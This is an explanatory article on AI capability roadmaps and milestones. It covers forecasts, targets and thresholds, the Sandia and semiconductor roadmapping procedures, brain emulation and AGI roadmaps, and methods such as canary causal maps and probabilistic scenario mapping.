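# Roadmaps and milestones for anticipating AI capabilities

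## What roadmaps and capability milestones are

A technology roadmap is a time-ordered plan or forecast that links a goal to the technical steps needed to reach it. A capability milestone is a step defined by a stated ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and achieving it marks progress toward a further goal or a risk. One such milestone was playing chess better than the human world champion, which a computer did in 1997. People who want to anticipate AI capabilities try to identify such milestones in advance, put them in order, and word them clearly enough that everyone will agree when a system has reached one.

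Published milestones are mostly single sentences that include a date. Such a sentence can mean at least four things, and readers who misread it can prepare for the wrong event.

### One sentence, four readings

An invented example of a capability milestone is "By the end of 2028, an AI system will complete, without human help, a software project that takes a skilled engineer a month."

When a forecaster says this, it is a *forecast*, a claim about what will happen. The forecaster need not want it to happen or do anything to bring it about. Readers can reasonably ask for a probability, and in January 2029 anyone can compare it with the outcome. The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* also counts predictions of a technology's performance or rate of spread as forecasts, so a forecast need not concern a date.

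A research director could put the same words into a company's plan for the coming years, where they would express a *target*, something people will try to do. A director who gives the project a one-in-five chance can still set the target in good faith, because ambitious targets are a normal way to direct staff and money, but a forecaster with the same belief would mislead readers by writing "will". Forecasters commonly use "target" in a different sense. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) uses "forecasting target" for whatever a forecaster is predicting, whether or not anyone is trying to achieve it.

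Now suppose the words appear in a company's safety policy, which requires the company to let outside testers examine any system that can do this before releasing it. The milestone has become a *capability threshold*, meaning that a developer or regulator has tied an obligation to it. The date now hardly matters. If a system reaches the threshold in early 2027, the duty begins then, and "2028" is at most a guess at when the testers should be ready. A threshold should be judged by whether anyone ran the test and whether the company then did what it had promised, rather than as a forecast.

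A *trigger* is similar to a threshold but looser. It is an observable event that people agree in advance to treat as the signal to start a review or an action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes one very close to the invented sentence. The paper is a RAND Corporation review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. It argues that when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, planners should revise the assumptions behind any scenario in which advanced AI is still far away.

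Finally, an analyst might record the length of the longest project that AI systems can finish each quarter, treating "a month" as one point on the scale. Project length is then an *indicator*, a quantity that people track over time as evidence of how near a milestone is. Many AI indicators come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score AI systems. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the leading systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so an analyst who picked a single benchmark today to follow progress toward 2028 might well find that it had stopped being informative by then.

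The same numbers can serve as an indicator, then a forecast, then a target. In the 1960s the engineer Gordon Moore tracked several measures of computer chips and found that the number of transistors per chip followed a smooth curve, which at that stage was an indicator. Extended into the future, the curve became a forecast, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that it predicted progress well enough for the US semiconductor industry to adopt it in a formal roadmap. According to *Technology roadmapping*, Kerr and Phaal's history of the method, companies were by then asking what they had to develop to keep the curve going, which made it a target. Outsiders have to read the curve differently after that point, because its later success partly reflects the industry working to keep it going.

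Rules, goals and trends in AI can also be mistaken for forecasts. A regulator can write a rule for systems that can design a pathogen without predicting that such systems will arrive. A company's announced research goal for 2028 may not be its honest estimate of when it will reach that goal. A rising line on a chart becomes a forecast only when someone claims that the rise will continue.

### Working forward and working backward

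Roadmap makers can work forward from today's technology to where it could lead, which is called *exploratory* work, or backward from a goal to what would have to come first, which is called *normative* work. Planners also call the normative direction *backcasting*, a word that John Robinson coined in 1982. The exploratory and normative labels are older, and Roberts (1969) critically appraised them in *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting*. The textbook section *Technology Forecasting Methods* uses "extrapolative" for the forward direction and cautions that many methods can serve in either direction, depending on how people apply them.

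The best-known success of exploratory forecasting in AI is in chess. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the playing strength of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception in a mostly poor record. They suggest that the forecast worked because chess had a widely accepted measure of human skill, which gave forecasters a quantity to extrapolate, while most AI forecasts have concerned something much vaguer.

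In 2009, 13 specialists at a workshop on human-level AI tried to agree on a series of milestones leading from the AI of the day to the human level (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019, *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*). They produced seven loosely connected scenarios, including general video-game playing, preschool learning, reading comprehension and, as the most advanced, doing ordinary human jobs. They could not agree on a route, partly because participants tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research. The organisers compared the problem to a mountain with many possible paths and no way to tell which was easiest. Normative work needs some agreement about what the goal requires, which the field lacked in 2009.

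Kerr and Phaal summarise guidance published in 1997 by the European Industrial Research Management Association, a club of large companies, which describes a more practical difference between the directions. A team working backward fixes its targets at the start and looks for ways to reach them, while a team working forward builds on a technology and arrives at its targets at the end. The association advised newcomers to begin with the backward method, partly because it is hard to interest people outside the research department in a forward-looking discussion.

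A backcast for AI can also start from a harm. A safety planner can begin with an AI system carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own, and ask what the system would have to be able to do first. The method is the same as for a desired goal, but the planner hopes to use the answer to prevent the harm.

Most real roadmaps mix the directions. The survey article *Foresight and Roadmapping Methodology* contrasts forecasting, which concentrates on the most likely future, with roadmapping, which covers possible, probable or preferable futures. Readers therefore have to check, for each step in a roadmap, whether its makers expect it or merely want it.

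### From corporate planning to AI

Kerr and Phaal trace roadmapping back to the early 1960s. One of their earliest examples is a 1963 chart of space missions from NASA, the US space agency. Its columns covered Earth orbit, the Moon and the planets, and each progressed from uncrewed missions to crewed operations. The chart had no dates, but in the accompanying talk the presenters guessed that a lunar base would come in the later 1970s. They also said that long stays on the Moon and crewed flights to the planets would both depend on experience gained in Earth orbit. No lunar base was built in the 1970s, but the presenters still seem to have been right about that dependency.

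The electronics company Motorola was using roadmaps by the mid-1970s to line up its research spending with its future products. A 1987 article about its process made the method famous among managers. Whole industries then adopted it, most visibly semiconductor makers, who began drafting shared roadmaps in the early 1990s.

Roadmapping came late to AI. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) found roadmaps for robotics, often from military planners, whose milestones for five, ten and fifteen years ahead seemed to rest on intuition. Brundage knew of no detailed, explicit roadmap for AI itself, and the 2009 workshop is not really an exception. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice still judged that nobody had made a roadmap to human-level AI in the strict sense, with arrows showing which developments lead to which others.

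### The trouble with a bare arrival date

For decades, forecasters had instead mostly asked one another when machines would match people, and two terms dominate their answers. In recent expert surveys, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though some older surveys define it less strictly. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive or economically valuable work, and Sarma and colleagues list eight competing definitions.

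A date alone gives a planner little to act on. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the median was 2047. A government planning around 2060 would have learned that the experts' forecast was now 13 years earlier, but not which developments had changed it or which signs to watch for in case it changed again.

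The dates also depend heavily on wording. The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labour", and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so a gap that wide reflects how people respond to questions more than it reflects the future of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue more generally that arrival dates lose value because they predict abstract, poorly defined notions, such as HLMI, for which no one has a measure of progress.

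Even a correct date can mislead, because people attach it to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

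Brundage raised a different objection, that the important events may come before human-level AI. In 2015, AI already far exceeded people at some tasks and fell far short at others. Someone worried about unemployment needs to know which tasks machines will take over, and that could happen for many tasks long before any system deserves to be called "human-level". A system could also help with a cyberattack or with biological weapons while remaining quite limited elsewhere. Brundage suggested that a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers even without dates. NASA's undated chart is a fair example of how that can work.

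Dates remain useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still call timelines significant for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe, and a planner would probably struggle to choose between a two-year and a ten-year programme without some view on timing. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive, but they concede that, as of early 2026, some credible forecasters expected it within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, much ordinary institutional preparation would come too late. A date is more useful when it comes with the steps that should precede it, because people can then notice early if the event is likely to come sooner or later than forecast.

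Specialists seem to have cared more about making forecasts useful than about predicting dates for some time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel to rate the importance of research questions in AI forecasting out of five. How forecasts could inform decision-makers averaged 4.54, compared with 3.68 for the implications of timelines and 3.0 for finding a minimum plausible timeline. Eight people scored each of these, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is large.

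### Who uses milestones now

Some AI laboratories use capability milestones as thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all tie extra precautions to specific dangerous capabilities, without waiting for AGI. Anthropic singles out AI research automation, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Other developers treat milestones as targets. The nonprofit FutureHouse, for instance, set out to build an "AI Scientist" that can generate hypotheses and direct experiments by itself.

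Evaluators measure what AI systems can do. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimates the *50% time horizon* of new systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes successfully half the time. Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and performance, and Apollo Research also tests models' capabilities. Forecasters turn milestones into questions and assign probabilities to the answers. The website Metaculus collects predictions from a large community, and the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts.

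Governments have started to test for milestones themselves, through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The wording of milestones matters to governments because it can affect the policy advice they get. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 about the arrival of AGI, in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

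## Drawing up a technology roadmap

One of the clearest procedures for drawing up a roadmap comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works mainly on national security. In the 1990s Sandia's budget was falling and it could no longer explore every technology that might be useful, so it needed a way to choose among them. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997) describes the procedure in three phases.

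### The Sandia procedure

In the first phase, the sponsors check whether a roadmap is worth making. The people who would use it must believe they have a problem it could help solve. The group that will act on the result has to lead the work, so an industry roadmap must be led by companies rather than the government. The sponsors also decide the scope and the time horizon, which for an industry is usually at least 10 to 15 years, with intermediate points every three to five years. This phase alone can easily take an industry six months, partly because many US companies did not know how to collaborate.

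Garcia and Bray insist that a roadmap start from a need. For example, a car that uses less fuel is a need, and lightweight composite materials are one possible way to meet it. A team that starts from the composites may never ask whether something else would work better.

The second phase has seven steps. The table applies them to Garcia and Bray's example, the fuel-efficient car, and to an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by itself) that can complete a month-long software project. The entries for the agent are only illustrations.

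| Step | Fuel-efficient car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the product | An energy-efficient vehicle | An agent that completes a month-long project without human help |
| 2. Set critical system requirements, with targets | 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005; also reliability, safety and cost | Share of projects completed, cost per project, security flaws, each with a figure and a year |
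| 3. List the technology areas | Materials, engine controls, sensors, modelling and simulation | Training methods, memory, error-checking, computing power |
| 4. Set technology drivers, with targets | Vehicle weight; speed of the computer that controls the engine | Error rate per step; how much earlier work the agent can take into account |
| 5. Identify alternatives, with time lines | Composites or other light materials, and when each could meet the weight target | Larger models, more practice on software tasks, teams of agents |
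| 6. Recommend alternatives | The materials worth funding | The methods worth funding |
| 7. Write the report | Status of each area, possible show-stoppers, areas left out | The same |

A *technology driver* is a variable that determines which technology the planners choose. They derive its target from the requirements in step 2. For a car to reach 80 miles per gallon, for example, its engine controls may have to adjust the engine every so many milliseconds, which requires a processor of a certain speed.

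In the third phase, a much larger group criticises the draft, often at a big workshop. The companies then write plans for carrying out the roadmap and review it regularly.

### Where AI gives no firm answer

A single AI company could meet the conditions of the first phase. An industry roadmap for the agent would be harder to start, because Garcia and Bray want participants to stick to shared needs, and AI companies compete to sell this kind of agent. The usual time horizon is also a problem. A 15-year AI roadmap drawn up in 2011 would have predated modern language models, which learn by predicting text.

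Choosing the product is easy, but setting the requirements is harder than it looks. Competent engineers will get about the same answer when they measure a car's fuel consumption, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a software project is finished. A team can get around this by picking a definition and sticking to it. The technology areas in step 3 are less certain. A lighter car burns less fuel whatever else its designers change, but memory and error-checking might not be separate problems for an agent. A larger model could improve both at once, or make a special memory system unnecessary.

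The procedure's main difficulty is at step 4. Suppose the project takes 1,000 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, the agent needs an error rate *p* such that (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.5, or about 0.07% per step. If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the tolerable error rate rises tenfold, to about 0.7%. It is higher still if some mistakes do no harm. Nobody knows in advance how good the finished agent will be at repairing its own work, so the target could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes it too imprecise to be much use to designers.

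The same problem affects step 5. Planners can estimate roughly how much computing power will be available in three years, but they can do little except extend recent trends to predict when more practice on software tasks will produce a given reliability. For step 6, Garcia and Bray accept expert judgement where no model exists. They also warn that planners often ignore *disruptive technologies*, which cannot meet today's targets but improve so quickly that they eventually replace the technology that can.

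Step 7 is straightforward, and for AI its lists of possible show-stoppers and of areas left out may be the most useful part of the report. The follow-up is harder, because reviewers are supposed to ask whether the targets would be met if all the recommended technologies succeeded. An engineer can estimate that for a car before building it, but someone would probably have to build and test the agent to find out.

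### How the semiconductor roadmap worked

Garcia and Bray also apply their seven steps to the roadmap of the semiconductor industry, the best-known example of the method. The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first version in 1992, after Japan had overtaken the United States in market share. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) was the work of 839 volunteer experts in twelve subject groups. More than half came from chip makers and about a fifth from their equipment and materials suppliers. Garcia and Bray explain that rival chip makers competed on chip design but needed much the same manufacturing technology, so they could cooperate on that technology.

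A central committee began with a table of headline targets for the next 15 years. The most important was the "half-pitch", half the distance between neighbouring lines on a memory chip. It was to shrink from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 65 in 2007 and 22 in 2016. Each group then worked out what its own area, such as lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), had to deliver by each date. The committee kept the headline targets ambitious because the groups tended to be cautious about their own areas. If it moved a headline target forward by a year, the targets that depended on it moved too by default. Each date was for when a technology would be in production, which meant that two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month with it.

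The groups coloured each target by how ready the industry was to meet it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of a solution, and red meant that nobody knew of one they could manufacture. Readers called a column of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The experts expected some red targets to be reached eventually, perhaps late, and thought others would never be reached. The 2001 edition complained that readers tended to treat any number in the tables as certain to happen, whatever its colour.

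The contributors revised the whole document every two years and updated the tables in between. In 1999 they warned that the industry could reach a technical barrier by 2005. Two years later they moved that date up to 2003, because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* follows one target through several editions. The 2001 edition called for a memory cell of 0.025 square micrometres in 2007, the 2005 edition relaxed this to 0.0324, and the 2007 edition tightened it to 0.0277. The series ended in 2015, and a successor with a broader agenda published its first report in 2017.

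### A forecast that helped itself come true

A chip factory needs lithography machines, chemicals and measuring instruments that all suit the same generation of chips. A supplier that finishes a new machine three years early has nobody to sell it to, and one that finishes late holds up everyone else. The roadmap gave all the suppliers a common date. Once enough companies planned around that date, each had more reason to expect the others to be ready, and the forecast became more likely to come true.

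The roadmap also helped people divide up the research. Kyu describes a 15-year horizon that covered about five generations of chips. Companies paid for their own work on the first two, the whole research community shared the work on the next two, and universities, government laboratories and industry consortia led the search for ideas for the fifth. Sematech, a US research consortium, used the roadmap to decide which projects to prioritise. But the roadmap had no budget or implementation plan, and it made no person or organisation responsible for any target. Its contributors also avoided endorsing particular solutions, so that researchers would stay free to look for others.

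The roadmap gave memory-chip researchers an early warning. In the 2001 edition, the red cells for memory-cell size began at the year 2013. Researchers could see that shrinking the existing design would not be enough, so they started early on a radically different transistor structure. They had a solution by 2007 and overcame the barrier by 2013, which Kyu judges was barely in time.

It is much less clear how much of the industry's progress the roadmap caused. Chips had followed Moore's trend for more than 25 years before the first edition, so the roadmap cannot have started the trend. The early editions aimed to quadruple the capacity of memory chips every three years, which means doubling it every 18 months, but according to Kyu the industry took two years to double it. Kyu concludes that the roadmap's effect is hard to demonstrate because demand, competition and the strengths of individual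 companies also mattered. Many leading experts kept giving their time, which suggests that companies found the exercise valuable, though a company might also send people just to learn what its rivals expected. Most plausibly, the roadmap prolonged an existing trend.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The semiconductor roadmap depended on an unusually helpful piece of physics. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard showed that if designers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor *k*, they can fit *k*² as many transistors into the same area, each one switches *k* times faster, and the power used per unit of area stays the same. With *k* equal to the square root of two, or about 1.4, the number of transistors doubles. Planners could use these equations to do step 4 of the Sandia procedure. They could start from a headline size and calculate much of what each group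 had to deliver, and they could see roughly where existing methods would fail.

The closest thing in AI is probably the "scaling laws", which relate a language model's computing power and training data to how accurately it predicts text. These relationships are quite regular, but a planner cannot use them to work out how accurate a model's predictions must be before it can finish a month-long software project.

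The second condition was an agreed measure. The 50% time horizon that METR estimates is perhaps AI's best counterpart to the half-pitch, since it is a single number that people can track for years. But unlike a length in nanometres, a time horizon depends on which tasks the testers pick.

AI companies do share suppliers, which was the third condition. They buy chips from a few designers and depend on the same factories and power grids, but their training methods and data are mostly trade secrets. Chip makers drew up a roadmap for the part of their business that they had in common, and for AI companies that part is hardware. A similar roadmap therefore looks feasible for computing power and electricity, but much less so for AI capabilities.

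The chip makers also had some luck. Their roadmap covered only one way of making chips, CMOS, which then accounted for over three-quarters of the market and, as Kyu notes, happened to have many years of shrinking ahead of it. AI developers have also invested heavily in one approach, and nobody knows how much further it will improve.

If AI companies managed to build such a roadmap, some people might not welcome it, because a shared date for a dangerous capability could help its developers coordinate and reach it sooner.

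### Three roadmaps, three kinds of step

AI researchers and their neighbours have still tried, and they have disagreed about what a step should be.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) based their roadmap on engineering capabilities. Their goal was a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as the original would. This required three main capabilities: scanning the brain, translating the scans into a software model, and running that model. Once these worked together, researchers would apply them to a simple organism such as a tiny worm, then to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. The plan was appealing because researchers wouldn't have to understand how intelligence works. They would need only a detailed inventory of the brain's parts and the rules for how those parts affect one another.

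The main uncertainty was how detailed the inventory had to be. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6, roughly from networks of firing neurons down to the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered how much warning people would get, which depended on which capability arrived last. If it was computing power, society would see emulations of more and more complex animals first. If it was interpreting the scans or modelling neurons, there might already be enough computing power to go quite suddenly from emulating simple brains to emulating human ones.

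Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still organised the field in a similar way, around recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the model in a body. Mapping had made great progress. The cost of reconstructing one neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies. But no one had simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and there were no convincing emulations yet, even of worms or flies. Researchers also still did not know how much detail an emulation needs.

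Sandberg and Bostrom argued that brain emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear way to measure how far it was from success. That advantage now looks smaller, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain emulation researchers have no standard criteria for judging an emulation. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. More people than that helped write the 2001 semiconductor roadmap, so unsurprisingly the brain emulation roadmap has done less to bring about its milestones than the semiconductor one did.

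In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which came out of the 2009 workshop on human-level AI, Adams, Arel and colleagues used tests of ability as milestones. They had no agreed starting point, so they took one from child development. One axis of their chart followed the stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, from an infant's senses and movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and their culture. They placed seven scenarios on this chart but did not map routes between them.

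One scenario was a test suggested by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. A robot arrives at a house it has never seen, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen, makes coffee the way the householder likes it and serves it in another room. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

Adams and colleagues deliberately left the abilities unordered because any fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Those working with robots wanted to start with perception and movement, while those working with logic wanted to start with language and inference. The lack of order kept the roadmap open to everyone, but it also meant that readers could infer little from one passed test about which would come next. The best available measure of progress was a rough count of the areas of human competence in which a system did well across several scenarios. A quarter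 of the areas would be interesting progress, half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that the system was close to the goal.

The third roadmap, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), used research programmes as its steps. Gil and Selman led the work for the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which held three workshops. The roadmap was partly a case for public money, and proposed national research centres with ten years of funding, supporting about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students. It also acknowledged that the technology industry held most of the data and specialised computers. By Garcia and Bray's standard this was a weakness, because companies that were not leading the roadmap would have to do much of the work.

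The chapter on integrated intelligence in the online version of the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* sets goals for 2040 and milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years. A few of the milestones are numerical. Within five years, for example, users were to carry out at least 20% of the maintenance and extension of AI systems just by interacting with them, and within ten years at least 80%. Most are much vaguer, such as the ten-year milestone that AI systems "will combine a broad spectrum of components and learning mechanisms".

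### Steps that language models made irrelevant

Capable language models made the 2019 roadmap more outdated than the others. Its contributors expected AI systems to draw on huge stores of machine-readable facts, and estimated that everyday cultural knowledge alone would require about a billion facts. Researchers would build these stores automatically from text and images, add large collections of common-sense knowledge, and then connect separate programs for deduction, analogy and other kinds of reasoning. The contributors expected that by about 2029, high-school-level models of cause and effect would let AI systems read and analyse scientific papers.

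By 2023 people were already using language models to summarise scientific papers and answer questions about them. The models had picked up much of the necessary knowledge by learning to predict text, and had not needed a billion-fact database or a separate program for each kind of reasoning. Databases are still useful for other purposes, and language models often look things up in them. Language models were the kind of disruptive technology that Garcia and Bray had described.

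Other parts of the plan are still useful. The Computing Community Consortium also wanted AI systems to be able, by about 2034, to distinguish real memories from plausible reconstructions and imagination. This has become more important with language models, which sometimes make up convincing facts. Milestones that describe what a system must do are more likely to stay relevant when methods change than those that describe a part researchers must build. The semiconductor roadmap faced less of this risk because it specified the size a memory cell had to reach and left the design to others.

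Adams and colleagues had described abilities, so most of their tests still made sense. They had left the abilities unordered, which now looks wise, because the child-development chart proved a poor guide to what would come first. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on school and university examinations, while no robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Language models also did not have to follow the reading scenario, in which a system starts with picture books and works its way up through the school grades.

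None of this completes any step toward copying a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. People who wanted brain emulation mainly as a route to human-level AI have less reason to pursue it now. Sandberg and Bostrom had foreseen that AI might reach that level before emulation did and make their field less relevant. They had also suggested that powerful AI could speed up neuroscience. AI tools that trace neurons through stacks of microscope images are a large part of why brain mapping has become so much cheaper.

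## Finding the milestones that later progress depends on

The 2009 workshop on human-level AI produced an unordered set of milestones, so readers could not tell which ones deserved the most attention. A planner with time to follow only a few would do well to pick those that make many others possible. Researchers who watch such a milestone as an early warning call it a *canary*, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air.

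### How the canary method works

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021; republished as a book chapter in 2024) proposes a method for finding these milestones. The organisers start with an event they want to anticipate, such as the arrival of high-level machine intelligence or the large-scale manipulation of voters. The method does not help them choose the event.

The organisers then ask experts about limits they know first-hand. Machine-learning researchers know where the methods they use every day fall short, and psychologists can describe human abilities that machines seem to lack. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers which milestones lead to high-level machine intelligence, because that question does not draw on their expertise. For voter manipulation, the organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns, who might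 report that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot.

Cremer and Whittlestone want a mixed group that includes, for example, specialists in child development and animal cognition, because they know the order in which abilities usually develop. A larger survey can then check which limits are widely accepted.

The organisers turn each limit into a milestone by describing what overcoming it would look like. For example, "voters notice that they are talking to a bot" might become "a bot holds a long political conversation without the voter noticing".

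Next, the experts draw a *causal map*, a diagram in which an arrow from milestone A to milestone B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The organisers can also give the arrow a stricter meaning, that B is impossible without A. The experts can draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one map together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, the experts look for canaries. A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning every route to some important later milestone passes through it. The experts must decide for themselves how many arrows count as "many".

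Here is an invented map with six nodes, whose goal is an AI agent that can complete a month-long software project.

| Milestone | Its arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| Spotting its own mistakes | Fixing faults in unfamiliar code; judging whether a part is finished; working alone for a week |
| Keeping accurate notes for weeks | Working alone for a week |
| Fixing faults in unfamiliar code | Working alone for a week |
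| Judging whether a part is finished | Working alone for a week |
| Working alone for a week | Completing a month-long project |
| Completing a month-long project | None (this is the goal) |

Spotting mistakes is a canary because it has three outgoing arrows, more than any other node. Working alone for a week has only one, but it is a bottleneck because every route to the goal passes through it. Seeing an agent do this would be a stronger but later sign that the goal was close.

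Small changes to the map can change which abilities are canaries. If the experts decided that good notes also help an agent fix faults and judge whether a part is finished, note-keeping would have three arrows too. Or suppose someone showed that a team of agents could split the project into day-long pieces, as long as each agent could tell when its piece was finished. An arrow would then run straight from that ability to the goal, and working alone for a week would no longer be a bottleneck.

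### The trial with 25 experts

To try out the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews that Cremer had done with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The experts had described the main limits, more than 30 in all, that kept the machine learning of the time from reaching high-level machine intelligence. Here that meant a system that does as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than in recent surveys.

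Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the causal map themselves, without the discussion among experts that they considered the most valuable part of the method. They called the map "far from definitive" and picked three candidate canaries from its about 30 nodes.

One milestone was a way of representing information that allows *variable binding*, which means attaching symbols to concepts so that a system can reuse them. Someone who understands "the cat chased the dog" can put any other animal in either role. Cremer and Whittlestone expected this ability to underlie grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

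*Flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and update as it learns, was itself a candidate. They gave a reason for each of its arrows. A system that reinterprets old information has to retrieve and change it. If rewards come long after the actions that earned them, the system has to remember what it did. Drawing an analogy means comparing something with a stored representation of something else.

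The last candidate was *positing unobservables*, which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as how many objects it contains or what a person intends. On the map, this ability depended on forming abstract concepts and led to reasoning about cause and effect.

### Did language models pass through these nodes?

Many of the abilities that were supposed to depend on the canaries have since arrived. Language models write grammatical prose and prove mathematical theorems, so if the map is right, they must have acquired some form of variable binding first. They may have, but developers did not build it as a separate part, and it is not obvious when a property of a model's internal representations first appears. Someone waiting for this canary would probably have noticed the fluent prose first. Inferring variable binding from good grammar would not help, because the canary could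 then never give a warning before the grammar appeared.

Flexible memory is the best candidate for a milestone that progress bypassed. An ordinary language model's parameters do not change while people use it, but it can reread earlier parts of a conversation, and developers have let it write notes and search documents. With this help, models can draw analogies, revise an interpretation when a user corrects them and keep working on long tasks. This arguably fits the definition of flexible memory. A researcher who took the term to mean a system that keeps learning from its own experience might say that models have advanced without it.

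Whether AI systems can posit unobservables is just as hard to judge. Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind a system that looks at a scene and works out what it cannot see. Language models can discuss a character's hidden motives, but they learned from text in which people had already put such motives into words.

For most of the map, nobody can tell whether progress went through the nodes or around them, partly because the map had no tests for whether a system had reached a node. The three canaries don't seem to have given anyone early warning of what language models would do.

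Asking experts about limits also tends to produce a list of separate missing abilities. Language models improved at many of these together as developers trained the same general kind of model on more text with more computing power. The map included "scalability", but the experts meant learning to handle more without needing disproportionately more data and computing power. Developers made progress without solving this problem by supplying enormous amounts of both.

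Cremer and Whittlestone's examples of past advances that unlocked others include neural networks with many layers and the standard procedure for training them in small steps. These arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. A future map might be better if it included training methods as well as abilities.

Cremer and Whittlestone anticipated several of these problems. They called the method a prototype and expected poorly understood milestones to split into smaller ones as research advanced. They noted that some of their nodes overlapped and that adding arrows could make other nodes canaries. They also expected maps to be less reliable for abstract events, such as high-level machine intelligence, than for narrow, near-term ones.

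Cremer and Whittlestone still thought an imperfect map was better than none, because scientists already use unstated maps of their own when they choose what to work on. They suggested setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, since missing a real one would be worse than watching a few false ones. That seems reasonable for a small map, but on a map with 30 nodes a low bar could leave planners watching most of them. A canary is also useful only if the later milestones take some time to follow. Cremer and Whittlestone also worried that a good map might speed up AI development.

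### Adding probabilities to the map

A causal map does not show when anything will happen. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposed a way to add dates, as part of a family of methods called *scenario mapping*. These methods use arrows to link many possible developments in a network, with no strict limit on how many developments it can include.

In one of them, scenario network mapping, workshop participants typically list several hundred possible developments and cut them to between 30 and 50. They can break any of these down further, and can add, remove or move them as new information arrives. According to the method's developer, the best format is roughly four half-day workshops with 20 experts. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) proposes a modified version for AGI.

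Gruetzemacher's own method, *judgmental distillation mapping*, reduces this material to a smaller map, usually with 6 to 20 nodes. Forecasters estimate dates directly only for the technologies at the start of the map, which are near enough for ordinary forecasting methods. They give each estimate as a range of dates with probabilities. A computer then draws a random date for each starting technology, follows the arrows to work out when the later ones would arrive, and repeats this many times to produce a range of dates for each later technology.

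The meaning of the arrows matters. Suppose a goal depends on two technologies, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If the goal needs both, the chance that both are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If either is enough, the chance that at least one is ready is 75%. Experts who agree only that both technologies "help" have not settled which number to use.

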